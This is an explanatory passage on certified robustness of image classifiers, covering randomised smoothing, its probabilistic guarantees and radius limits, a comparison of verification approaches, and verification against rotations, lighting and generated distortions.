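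Randomised smoothing works with any classifier. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent class. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that this majority vote is robust within the $\ell_2$ radius

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the two most likely classes, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the radius is 1.16.

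The verifier uses only the network's outputs, so the network's size affects only the time per run. But the verifier estimates probabilities from samples, so there is a small chance that a certificate is wrong. The sample size also limits the certified radius. If the network assigns all 100,000 noisy copies of an input to the same class and the user accepts a 0.1% chance of error, the largest possible radius is about $3.8\sigma$.

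| Approach | What the certificate covers | Kind of guarantee | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier for ReLU networks | the given network | deterministic | milliseconds to hours |
| Lipschitz network | a network built for the purpose | deterministic | one run |
| Randomised smoothing | the majority vote over noisy copies | high probability | often thousands of runs |

An $\ell_2$ certificate is much weaker when every pixel can change. Changing all $d$ values of an image by $\delta$ produces an $\ell_2$ change of $\delta\sqrt{d}$, so the $\ell_2$ radius of 1.16 guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ radius of only 5.3/255 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.8/255 for an ImageNet image. Some Lipschitz networks, such as SortNet, work with the $\ell_\infty$ norm directly.

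### Changes outside a norm ball

A common objection is that real attackers don't have to keep every pixel within 1/255 of its original value. They can rotate an image, change the lighting or put a sticker on a road sign. Albarghouthi noted in 2021 that most work on neural network verification had focused on norm balls around images.

The methods can also handle input sets other than such balls. AI2 verified robustness to brightening, and DeepPoly verified robustness to rotations. Another technique connects a second network, which generates altered images, to the input of the classifier, and the verifier treats both as one network. A competition benchmark by the Marabou team does this with a generator that shears, or slants, MNIST digits. Only the few numbers that control the distortion can vary. Six tools settled all 72 queries, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples.

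This only partly answers the objection. A proof about generated images covers only what the generator can produce, which may differ from what a camera records. DeepPoly's rotation proof and MetaRoom both use boxes of pixel values, which are tight enough only for small changes, and MetaRoom's camera movements are far smaller than those of any real robot. For a sticker, a verifier would need a list of permitted positions and colours, but an attacker could use others.
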